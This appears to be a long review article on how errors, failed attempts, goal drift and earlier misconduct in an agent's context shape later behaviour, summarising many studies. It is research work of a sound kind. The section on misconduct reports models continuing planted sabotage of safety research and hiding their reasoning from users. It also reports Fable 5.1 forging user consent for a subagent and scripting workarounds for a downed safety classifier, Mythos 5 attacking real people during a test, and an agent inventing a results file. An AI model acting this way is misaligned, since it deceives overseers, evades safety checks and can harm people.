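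The results in the first and last rows probably differ because of the task. Both rows involve the same family of models, with reasoning on and earlier traces removed, so neither setting can explain the difference. In the running sum, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the words again. In the other task, the model was instructed to study a failed solution to the current problem and could borrow its approach. Reasoning seems to protect a model better from a record of unrelated slips than from a bad attempt at the problem it's working on.

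An agent on a long task meets both, and it usually can't ignore its record because it has to keep working with the files it has already edited. Cheng and colleagues also had one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, repeatedly revise its own latest answer. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. This is an argument for retrying without the failed attempt in context.

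The strongest models tested did much better. On four sets of competition maths problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4, though each set had only 10 to 21 problems. The Gemini figures may be unreliable, because half of Gemini 3 Pro's twelve listed scores are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looks like a copying mistake. If the Gemini 2.5 Pro scores are right, that model lost at most 7.5 points here, far less than on the spatial questions in *Pigeonholing*. The 2,048-token limit may explain some of that difference, but the tasks and instructions also differed.

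GPT-5 is already more than a year old, and none of the three studies tested GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. They also didn't test agents that keep their earlier reasoning in context, as Claude Fable 5.2 does by default. The Qwen3 models that escaped self-conditioning couldn't see their earlier reasoning. Keeping it in context should make little difference if they escaped because of their training, but if they escaped because the reasoning was missing, an agent that can reread all its old reasoning may be more affected by its own mistakes than the Qwen3 result suggests.

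## Can a model recover from a flawed line of reasoning?

A reasoning model's trace often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check that", and sometimes the check finds a real mistake. To measure how often models catch their mistakes, researchers need traces with known flaws, which they usually create by writing the beginning of the trace for the model.

In most open models, one marker opens the reasoning trace and another closes it, so the method is simple:

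1. The researcher gives the model a question and opens the trace.
2. The researcher inserts some flawed reasoning and leaves the trace open.
3. The model continues from the last word, as though it had written everything before it.
4. The researcher compares its accuracy with its accuracy when it starts from the question alone.

This only works if the model treats the inserted text as its own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, that someone might have edited their traces. The models were usually only a little better than chance at detecting edits, even when the researchers had deleted half of the trace or replaced it with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They detected edits to other models' traces about as well as edits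 to their own. Closed models' interfaces don't let researchers start a trace, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

### Recognising a bad start and escaping it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of text. The question in the table is to find *p*(8), the value of a polynomial at 8.

| Kind of thought | Where it came from | Example |
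|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Stock phrases that the researchers strung together | "Let me break this down step by step", with nothing after it |
| Irrelevant | A trace for a different question | Reasoning about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A trace for a slightly altered question | A calculation of *p*(6) |
| Incorrect | A failed trace by a weak model | A calculation that ends in 1/9 instead of 3/56 |

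In the first test, DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters received a question and a thought, and had to classify the thought as useful or not. They identified most of the first three kinds of unhelpful thought, and the larger models were nearly perfect on irrelevant ones. They did badly on incorrect thoughts, but the prompt had told them not to solve the question themselves, which would have been the obvious way to check.

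When the researchers put the same thoughts into the models' own traces, accuracy fell for every kind of thought. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Evidently, a model that can recognise a useless thought may still fail to abandon it.

The researchers read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model, each starting with the first tenth of an irrelevant trace. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant problem. In 29, it paused to check its work, but it checked a step within the wrong problem and never returned to the question. It returned to the question in 16 of 30 successes.

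Larger models were no better at recovering from irrelevant reasoning. After the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. With full-length irrelevant traces, model size made little difference.

Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text was an incorrect thought or a full-length misdirecting one, but accuracy was still at most half its normal level.

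These results probably overstate the danger to an agent. A model working on a polynomial seldom switches to an unrelated subject such as photosynthesis by itself. The full-length misdirecting and incorrect traces could also end with a finished answer, in which case the model had little left to do except repeat it. Yang, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that studying natural mistakes would be closer to everyday use, but such mistakes are hard to locate and even to define.

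### Why early errors do the most damage

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined the first step of a reasoning trace as everything before the first "Alternatively". They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer competition maths questions right after this step, and compared that early answer with its answer after the full trace. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Hard questions would make both answers more likely to be wrong even if the first step had no influence, but the gap remained when the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty.

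To test for a causal effect, researchers took correct solutions, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10. The model got 94.8% right when it continued from the correct versions and 28.5% when it continued from the altered ones. Because the altered number was the result of a nearly complete solution, this test measures copying more than the ability to find an early mistake.

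Their benchmark, LaBoR, is a better test of recovery. Each of its 53 competition questions comes with a flawed first step from which neither the 7-billion-parameter model nor a 14-billion one had recovered. Seven of the eight open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from the question alone, a drop of roughly two to six questions. Qwen3-235B, which scored highest at 47.2%, showed no drop. The effect is much milder than in the other two tests, which hints that stronger models may cope better with plausible mistakes than with irrelevant text.

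Early errors also have more time to cause others. In *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark the errors in a trace and link each one to the earlier error that had probably caused it. When they corrected only the later errors, the original error kept producing more. Correcting the original slowed the spread, even when it had already led to others. The error counts look inflated, though. On one competition test, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged nearly 50 marked errors each.

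Reasoning models often finish one solution and then try another in the same trace. Jiang and colleagues report that this seldom helps and recommend stopping after the first solution. Among cases where at least one solution was wrong, later solutions replaced a wrong answer with a right one 1% to 7% of the time, and a right answer with a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time. Later solutions therefore did more harm than good overall, but these figures don't measure how often a right answer is lost, because they exclude the cases where it survived.

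The timing of a correction mattered too. The researchers inserted a prompt to tell the model there was a mistake near the start of the trace. When the prompt came during Qwen3-8B's first solution, the model properly corrected the mistake 67% of the time. When it came during later solutions, the model did so in only about 5% of cases. It usually changed the wording and then kept reasoning from the same error.

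### Going back to an earlier point

If errors spread through a trace, a harness could discard everything after the first one and let the model continue from there. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested this on problems from AIME 2026, an American maths competition, that Qwen3-4B had got wrong:

1. They cut each failed trace at ten evenly spaced points.
2. From each cut, the model wrote 16 new continuations.
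3. They recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

In the paper's examples, the success rate was high when the model continued from early cuts, then dropped sharply for later cuts and stayed low. The drop may mark the point where the reasoning went wrong. However, the continuation had to fit within the original length limit, so a later cut also left the model less room to finish.

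Other experiments found a more gradual loss. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions it got right only some of the time. Its accuracy was 50.3% from the question alone, 38.3% after the first 30% of a wrong trace and 70.3% after the first 30% of a right one. Accuracy could still drop sharply within single traces, because drops at different points would average out to a gradual decline.

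A model can change its answer when it rewrites only the end of its reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) removed the last quarter of reasoning traces by five open models and had the models write it again. Depending on the model and the test, the models gave the same answer again 14% to 62% of the time when it was wrong and 45% to 96% of the time when it was right. A new answer may also be wrong, but because right answers tended to recur more often, the researchers could improve majority voting by giving more weight to answers that recurred.

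Going back helps only when there is some sign that the trace is flawed. Let *s* be the beginning of a trace. A model's overall chance of success is the average, over all the beginnings it might write, of its chance of success from each one:

*P*(correct) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(correct | *s*)

If the harness discards the beginning of a model's reasoning at random, expected accuracy stays the same, because the model writes the replacement from the same distribution. Accuracy improves when the harness discards bad beginnings more often than good ones. An agent might recognize a bad beginning from a failed test or an objection from the user.

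### The same words in a new message

Jeon and colleagues also tried inserting "Wait", "Solve with a different way." or, for comparison, "turtle" into the open trace at each cut. None of these did much better than continuing with no added text. The success rate was substantially higher when they sent the same words as a new user message and the model began a new reply.

The researchers built a correction method, UPTURN, around this result. One small network estimates which attempts are wrong, and another chooses a paragraph break where each of those should be cut. The method keeps the text before the cut, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and has the model finish. Across four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and six maths benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

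The baseline in that comparison made 32 separate attempts at each question. UPTURN made 16 attempts and retried each suspect one once, so it also produced at most 32. The comparison measured the share of attempts that were correct. When the first network chose a single answer to each question, accuracy was 52.0% for the baseline and 63.0% for UPTURN, so a user who wanted one answer would gain 11 points rather than 18.

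Much of the gain seems to come from the length limit. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's attempts averaged about 7,700 on one benchmark. Many of them must have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and a request to be concise would help such attempts finish even if their reasoning was sound. With a limit of about 24,000 tokens, the gain disappeared for both Qwen3 models and shrank to 7 points for a DeepSeek model.

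It's also unclear whether the models were responding to the user's words. If the cut fell inside the reasoning trace, the researchers closed the trace before adding the message, which ended the old line of thought. Even an empty user message raised accuracy, although the wording made some further difference. An agent's harness could easily close the trace and add a message too, but the researchers tested only maths and science questions, not code or tool use.

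### Practising recovery

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt a problem many times and making the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt normally starts from the question, so a good model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. If it solves a problem 97% of the time, all 16 attempts in a batch will succeed 61% of the time, leaving no difference between them to learn from.

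Kim and colleagues instead started training partway through failed attempts. They found 2,147 problems that their small model almost always solved, took one failed trace for each, and cut it at a point from which the model would still succeed about half the time. Training from those points raised the model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems from the beginning gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%.

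The two successful kinds of training had very different effects on recovery. The table gives accuracy on questions that the models sometimes got wrong.

| Training | From the question alone | After 30% of a wrong trace | After 30% of a right trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

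Training on wrong starts roughly halved the harm they did to the model's performance, but the model also benefited less from correct ones. It may have learned to rely less on earlier reasoning in general. Training on the harder problems improved the model overall but made it more vulnerable to a wrong start.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, using practice traces that began with a single wrong step. Their Qwen3-4B model then solved 24 of 100 problems that began this way, compared with 19 after ordinary training, and both versions did equally well on normal problems. The five-problem difference could easily be due to chance.

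Nam and colleagues trained models to answer correctly despite wrong answers in their context. They put the errors in earlier replies or in the user's suggestion and rewarded correct answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy was 43% higher when the errors were in earlier replies and 60% higher when they came from the user. These are relative gains, averaged over three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and they were uneven. With errors in earlier replies, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 47% to 65% on questions about social situations but did not improve on academic ones.

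The 60% figure also depends on a weak baseline, which makes the alternative to ordinary training look better than it is. On one science test where the user made a wrong suggestion, ordinary training had lowered one model's score from 72% to 14%. Nam and colleagues add that the gains don't necessarily help a model correct its own answers over several turns, because it may be unable to solve the problem.

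Training can therefore teach a small model to recover from a bad start, at least in maths. Kim and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for frontier models, which already solve most of their training problems, but they tested it only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Keeping or discarding old traces

A flawed reasoning trace can mislead the model only within one reply if the provider then discards it. But newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI can keep old traces. In December 2025, the developer ihower reported in *Allow configuration for passing previous thinking tokens* that Google's Gemini 3 also kept them if the harness sent them back.

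Keeping traces has a cost, since Anthropic bills them as input each time. Measurements of the benefit are mixed:

- **Tool use.** *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping traces improved Qwen3 models' scores by about 2% to 5% on tasks with several turns of tool calls.
- **Keeping track of changes.** In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen models worked through episodes of 8 or 16 turns. Reasoning at each turn made a large difference, and keeping the old reasoning made a smaller one.
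- **Conversation.** *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found no benefit for a Qwen model in three kinds of dialogue. On a ten-point scale for reaching social goals, for example, it scored 8.0 with its old traces and 8.2 without them.

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) argues that the effect of deleting traces depends on the model, so results for Qwen may not apply to Claude or GPT.

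Seeing earlier reasoning traces also changes how much a model reasons. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when it couldn't see its earlier traces and about 3,600 when it could. A model that reuses its earlier reasoning saves effort, but it probably also reuses any errors in it. When the researchers discarded the traces and used plain text instead of the usual chat format, leaving only commands in the history, more than 80% of turns contained almost no reasoning. The models continued the pattern in their history, as a model does when it repeats its own mistakes.

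None of these measurements separates sound traces from flawed ones, so an average gain of 3% could combine a large benefit from sound traces with serious harm from flawed ones. The experiments with inserted thoughts don't show whether old flawed traces do harm either, because they test a flaw in the problem the model is currently solving, whereas a trace from 20 turns ago may concern something the agent has already finished.

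Until someone tests this directly, it seems sensible to keep traces by default and drop them once a conclusion in them turns out to be false. Anthropic lets developers drop traces from a conversation, and its interface reports which ones the model no longer sees. Knowing which ones to drop is difficult. The reasoning text Anthropic returns is always a summary, and many of its models return none by default, so Claude may be rereading a flawed argument that the developer has never seen. Even a full trace might not give the real reasons for an action. A developer will more often learn of the flaw from its results, such as a failed test, and may then have to drop every trace written since the error, because the later ones may depend on it.

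## Do earlier misconduct and lost goals carry over into later behaviour?

An agent can have all its facts right and still do something it shouldn't. Suppose the user in the README task allows the agent to change only the README, but the agent also edits the server's code. From then on, its context contains both the rule and an example of breaking it.

Goal drift is an agent's growing departure from its assigned goal during a run. It doesn't require false or missing information, because the goal usually stays in the system prompt unchanged throughout.

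### Running an investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a model the portfolio manager of a fictional firm. The system prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to switch goals. If the agent gave in, it then received articles praising the fund's strategy.

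The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

The four models date from 2024, so their scores may not hold for current models. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" lowered drift significantly in every case. Under the plain prompt, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, so part of this drift may come from models acting on their training to be considerate assistants when the instruction is loosely worded.

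In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then switch to cutting emissions. By then, its context was full of trades that had been correct under the profit goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

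To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so length alone explained little of it, although Hadeliya and colleagues found that length alone can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the higher the drift score.

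One paper concludes that agents drift mainly by copying the pattern in their context. But in its test, a model that copies gibberish can't call its tools, and the scoring counts this as maximum drift even though the model hasn't adopted another goal. Most of the correlations between this test and ordinary drift also weren't statistically significant.

### Taking over another agent's run

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through the original test with 30 quarters of pressure, and none drifted beyond minor fluctuations. To make the test harder, they took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from profit and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. They counted a model as having inherited the drift if it kept drifting.

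In one test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt, without announcing the change, to ask for low emissions. In a second, related test, the system prompt and a user message set opposite goals from the start.

| Model | Continuing GPT-4o-mini's drifted run | Own history, rewritten goal | System prompt against user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Followed the assigned goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt in every run |
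| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Did better than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
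| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal | Second only to the GPT models |

How well a model followed its system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would inherit drift. Qwen3 did well on the direct conflict test but badly on both tests that included a history. Reasoning helped when models took over a drifted run, much as it protected Qwen3 models from self-conditioning on their errors.

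The new model also inherits GPT-4o-mini's portfolio, which complicates the scores. Menon and colleagues measure drift from what the fund holds at each step. With *R* invested in the right stocks, *W* in the wrong ones and a total budget of *T*, the score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (*R* − *W*) / *T*

Suppose the new model takes over a fund with $80 in the wrong stocks and $20 in the right ones, for a score of 0.8. It then puts $10 a quarter into the right stocks and sells nothing. If prices stay the same, it still scores 0.4 after ten quarters, although every purchase was correct.

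Several models behaved this way in a version with a temporary goal. They violated the system prompt, which included an instruction to use the whole budget, including stocks already held. But failing to undo another agent's actions is different from adopting its goal. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini struggled too. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning are better evidence of inherited drift, because their own actions generally made the drift worse.

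In a second setting, an agent managing an emergency room queue was told to put insured patients first, while staff messages and simulated deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over a run that had already drifted, and only Qwen3 still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Drift here means treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score shows that a model follows instructions but doesn't show that it behaves well.

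### Continuing a sabotage attempt

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers plainly wrong conduct. The models played research agents inside an AI company, in a suite of 297 scenarios. For the continuation test, a separate model wrote histories in which the agent reasons about sabotaging the research and starts to do it. The testers cut these histories off at various points and had the model under test continue from there.

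| Model | Sabotage when starting afresh | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

A history of sabotage led three of the four models to continue it in a small share of cases, although the testers never saw them sabotage anything unprompted. The remaining cases aren't all successes, since a model could stop the sabotage without telling anyone about it.

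Mythos Preview was also more deceptive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the other two, and AISI doesn't know why.

Anthropic runs a broader test of this kind on its own models. In the audit described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an investigator model can insert harmful turns written in the tested model's voice, and a judge model then scores how concerning the later behaviour is. On this measure, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, so newer models don't always resist better. The scores can rank models, but they don't measure how often a model continues to misbehave or how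 it would have acted without the inserted turns.

Misconduct can also spread from one context to another. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, of Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions:

- A subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent wasn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 tried to start a new subagent with an instruction that claimed to come from the user. The harness blocked the command.
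- While a safety classifier was down, a near-final version of the model wrote a script for working around future outages and saved it as a skill, a file of instructions for later use.

An agent that received either text would see an ordinary instruction, with no sign that another agent had written it to avoid a check. It could then continue the misconduct without realising it.

### Copying, playing a role or assuming permission

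A model that continues earlier misconduct may simply be imitating the pattern. It may also be inferring from its record what kind of agent it is supposed to be, and behaving accordingly. Or it may assume the earlier steps were authorised because nobody objected to them.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If the model is imitating its record, it should repeat the same kind of misconduct. If it is playing a bad character, it should also misbehave in ways the record doesn't show. If it assumes the earlier steps were allowed, it should stop once someone makes clear that they weren't.

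The best evidence for role-playing comes from training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) starts from emergent misalignment, a known effect in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. Copying can't explain the difference, because the code is the same. The model seems to learn something about the intentions of whoever would write such code.

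The study found a small set of directions in the model's activations that represent this bad character and existed before the training. Removing them throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on the insecure code produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases.

A record of misconduct in the context might activate the same character without any training, but these experiments don't test that. AISI's continuation rate doesn't test it either, because it measures only whether the model continues sabotage already under way, not whether it starts to misbehave in other ways. The goal-drift studies have the same limit because their agents choose between only two goals. They show that a record can prolong a particular kind of behaviour, which is a weaker result than emergent misalignment.

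Some of the goal drift could have happened because the models assumed it was permitted. In Menon and colleagues' simulation, an agent that drifted received messages praising the new direction, so a model that took over the run could reasonably conclude that the firm had approved it. The test with the rewritten prompt is also ambiguous, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking under a prompt that now asked for low emissions, with no explanation for the mismatch. The news and emails had also been reversed and now favoured profit. Even so, the same model switched goals when it could reason first, so the record didn't make the new goal impossible to follow.

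Permission is a much less likely explanation for the sabotage results. The histories showed an intent to sabotage, and Mythos Preview often hid what it was doing, which a model would have little reason to do if it believed its work was approved. Hiding the sabotage fits a model playing a deceptive character, but the model could also have been imitating the agent in the history if that agent was already hiding what it did.

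A better test would keep the earlier actions identical and change only the reason given for them, as the security-course version does in training. For example, the user could approve the actions in one history, object in another and say nothing in a third. Neither goal-drift study made this comparison. Arike and colleagues did swap histories between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift in its purchases when it continued GPT-4o-mini's runs. This suggests that the contents of the history matter, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

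### Histories the model didn't write

In most of these tests, the model continues a history that it would probably never have produced itself. UK AISI acknowledges that models may not meet such situations in real use, though one model could inherit another's work if a company uses several. Models already hand over to each other in some cases, such as when a safety classifier flags cyber-related content in Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over.

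Anthropic starts some audit sessions from real internal sessions, including ones in which a model acted recklessly. It does this sparingly, partly because an older model's transcript differs from what a newer model would write. The rewritten-prompt test avoids this problem by using the model's own history, but that history contains no misconduct.

A model may also notice that the situation is artificial. This is a different skill from detecting edits to its own reasoning, which the open models in Napa and colleagues' study could barely do. When asked, all four Claude models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's behavioural audit, based on the models' internal activations. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Claude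 Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this makes the behaviour better or worse.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave unusually well, in which case Opus 4.7's rate of zero is too reassuring. Or it might continue the sabotage because it thinks nothing is at stake, in which case Mythos Preview's 7% overstates the danger.

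During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real.

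## Should failed attempts stay in the context?

Suppose the agent in the README task draws its diagram in a notation that the project's documentation tool can't display, and the tool returns an error. The harness could leave the diagram and the error in the context and call the model again. It could delete both, so the model starts again from the context it had before the attempt. Or it could delete both and add a short note that the tool doesn't support this notation. Each option has supporters, and the best choice seems to depend largely on whether the failed attempt contains information the agent couldn't get elsewhere.

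### What a recorded failure can teach

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), from the team behind the general-purpose agent Manus, makes the best-known argument for keeping failed attempts in the context. Ji argues against the common impulse to clean up the record and retry because "erasing failure removes evidence". In Ji's experience, a model that sees a failed action and the resulting error becomes less likely to try something similar. Keeping the record unedited is also cheaper because the provider can reuse its earlier computation. Reused input to Claude Sonnet then cost a tenth of the normal price.

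Ji gives no measurements of error recovery, and another piece of advice in the same post suggests a reason to remove failed attempts. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. The same tendency may well lead a model to copy failed actions as well as successful ones.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this question directly on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had just made a tool call that failed. The right response was to repeat the call if the fault was temporary, correct it if an argument was bad, or stop and tell the user if access was denied. Models often got this wrong when the error was left in the tool result. In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases where the fault was temporary.

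A note that restated the error and gave the next step helped a great deal. The researchers then put this note in a new user message and compared keeping the failed call with deleting it. Keeping the call added little. On artificial tasks, it was better by 3.8 percentage points for the smaller models and 1.9 for the larger ones, which the researchers count as equivalent.

The difference was larger in histories from real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it deleted, compared with about 23% when it had no note. A second Qwen model chose correctly in 55.6% and 51.1% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance. All these cases come from only six sessions.

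Deleting the failed call could also make the model's decisions much worse if the note went in the wrong place. With the ordinary record, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time after being denied access. The rate fell to 2% when the harness deleted the call and attached the note to the user's original request, but was 100% when the harness kept the call and put the note in a new message.

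Clear error messages have helped in other tests too. Woo and colleagues cite one in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks a model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. They also ran a coding agent on tasks where a data service refused it access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with their notes switched on, but invented a results file in 5 of the 12 runs without them.

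In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through planning tasks, such as choosing a set of courses, and resumed them from the same point with different versions of the record. The table gives the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

| Model | Failures kept | Failures summarised | Failures deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
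| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

Every model did best when the failures stayed in its context, but the comparison favours keeping them. The researchers used only tasks on which an agent had already succeeded with its failures in view. The failures were also especially useful, because a failed check in these tasks shows that a particular course doesn't fit a particular slot, and an agent that loses this fact has to check again.

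A record of failed attempts can stop being useful later in a run. In one run, the context held six failed checks for the same slot. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five continuations with the full record, but in none with a summary or no record. From step 17 on, it succeeded every time under all three conditions, and by step 27 the summary also cost 8% less than the full record.

### How a failed attempt attracts the next one

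In very small models, a visible failure makes a repeat more likely, not less likely as Ji claims. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters a choice of four tool calls. The models assigned the failing call an average probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% after the harness had recorded the call and its error message.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had taken place. If *a* is the failed call, the rise in its log-probability is the sum of two parts:

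[log *P*(*a* | neutral record) − log *P*(*a* | no record)] + [log *P*(*a* | failure record) − log *P*(*a* | neutral record)]

The first part, the effect of having the call's text in the context, averaged about 14.5. The second, the effect of learning that the call failed, averaged 2.8, though it should have been negative. Gumaan suggests that the error message made the call slightly more likely because it named the tool and its argument again. When the models repaired Python programs, the second part was slightly negative, but far too small to offset the first.

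Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the rise. Deleting the attempt led to the most repeated failures once a model could act for itself. In 24 tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 31% of failed actions under the ordinary record exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 16% under the description and 80% under deletion. The model always chose its most probable output, so when the harness restored the earlier context, the model made the same call again. A clean retry therefore needs some source of variation, such as random sampling or a note. Although the description reduced repeats, the model completed 33% of tasks with it, the same as with deletion, compared with 42% with the ordinary record.

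Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes a formal case for clearing the context. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀, and every later attempt, made with a failure in the context, succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)]

Yang fits this to published figures for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with the same chance of success would have reached 98.6%, and the formula gives a *p*₁ of only 11%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts in the context. But the issues left after a first attempt are mostly the hard ones, which would lower the success rate of later attempts even with a clean context. Yang's own comparison shows how large this effect can be. Another agent, USEagent,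 started each attempt with a clean context and solved 49.5% of issues within five attempts, when independence would predict 86.7%. That gap is about twice as large as Verdent's.

### Verma's fresh retries

A fair test has to give the same failed problems to a model with and without its old attempt. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python problems. A model that failed its first attempt got up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

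- **Fresh retry:** the original problem and nothing else.
- **Failure notice:** the problem, the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
- **Test feedback:** the problem, the failed program, an input it got wrong, and the expected and actual outputs.
- **Written reflection:** the same as test feedback, with an instruction to explain the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

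| Parameters | First attempt only | Fresh retry | Failure notice | Test feedback | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

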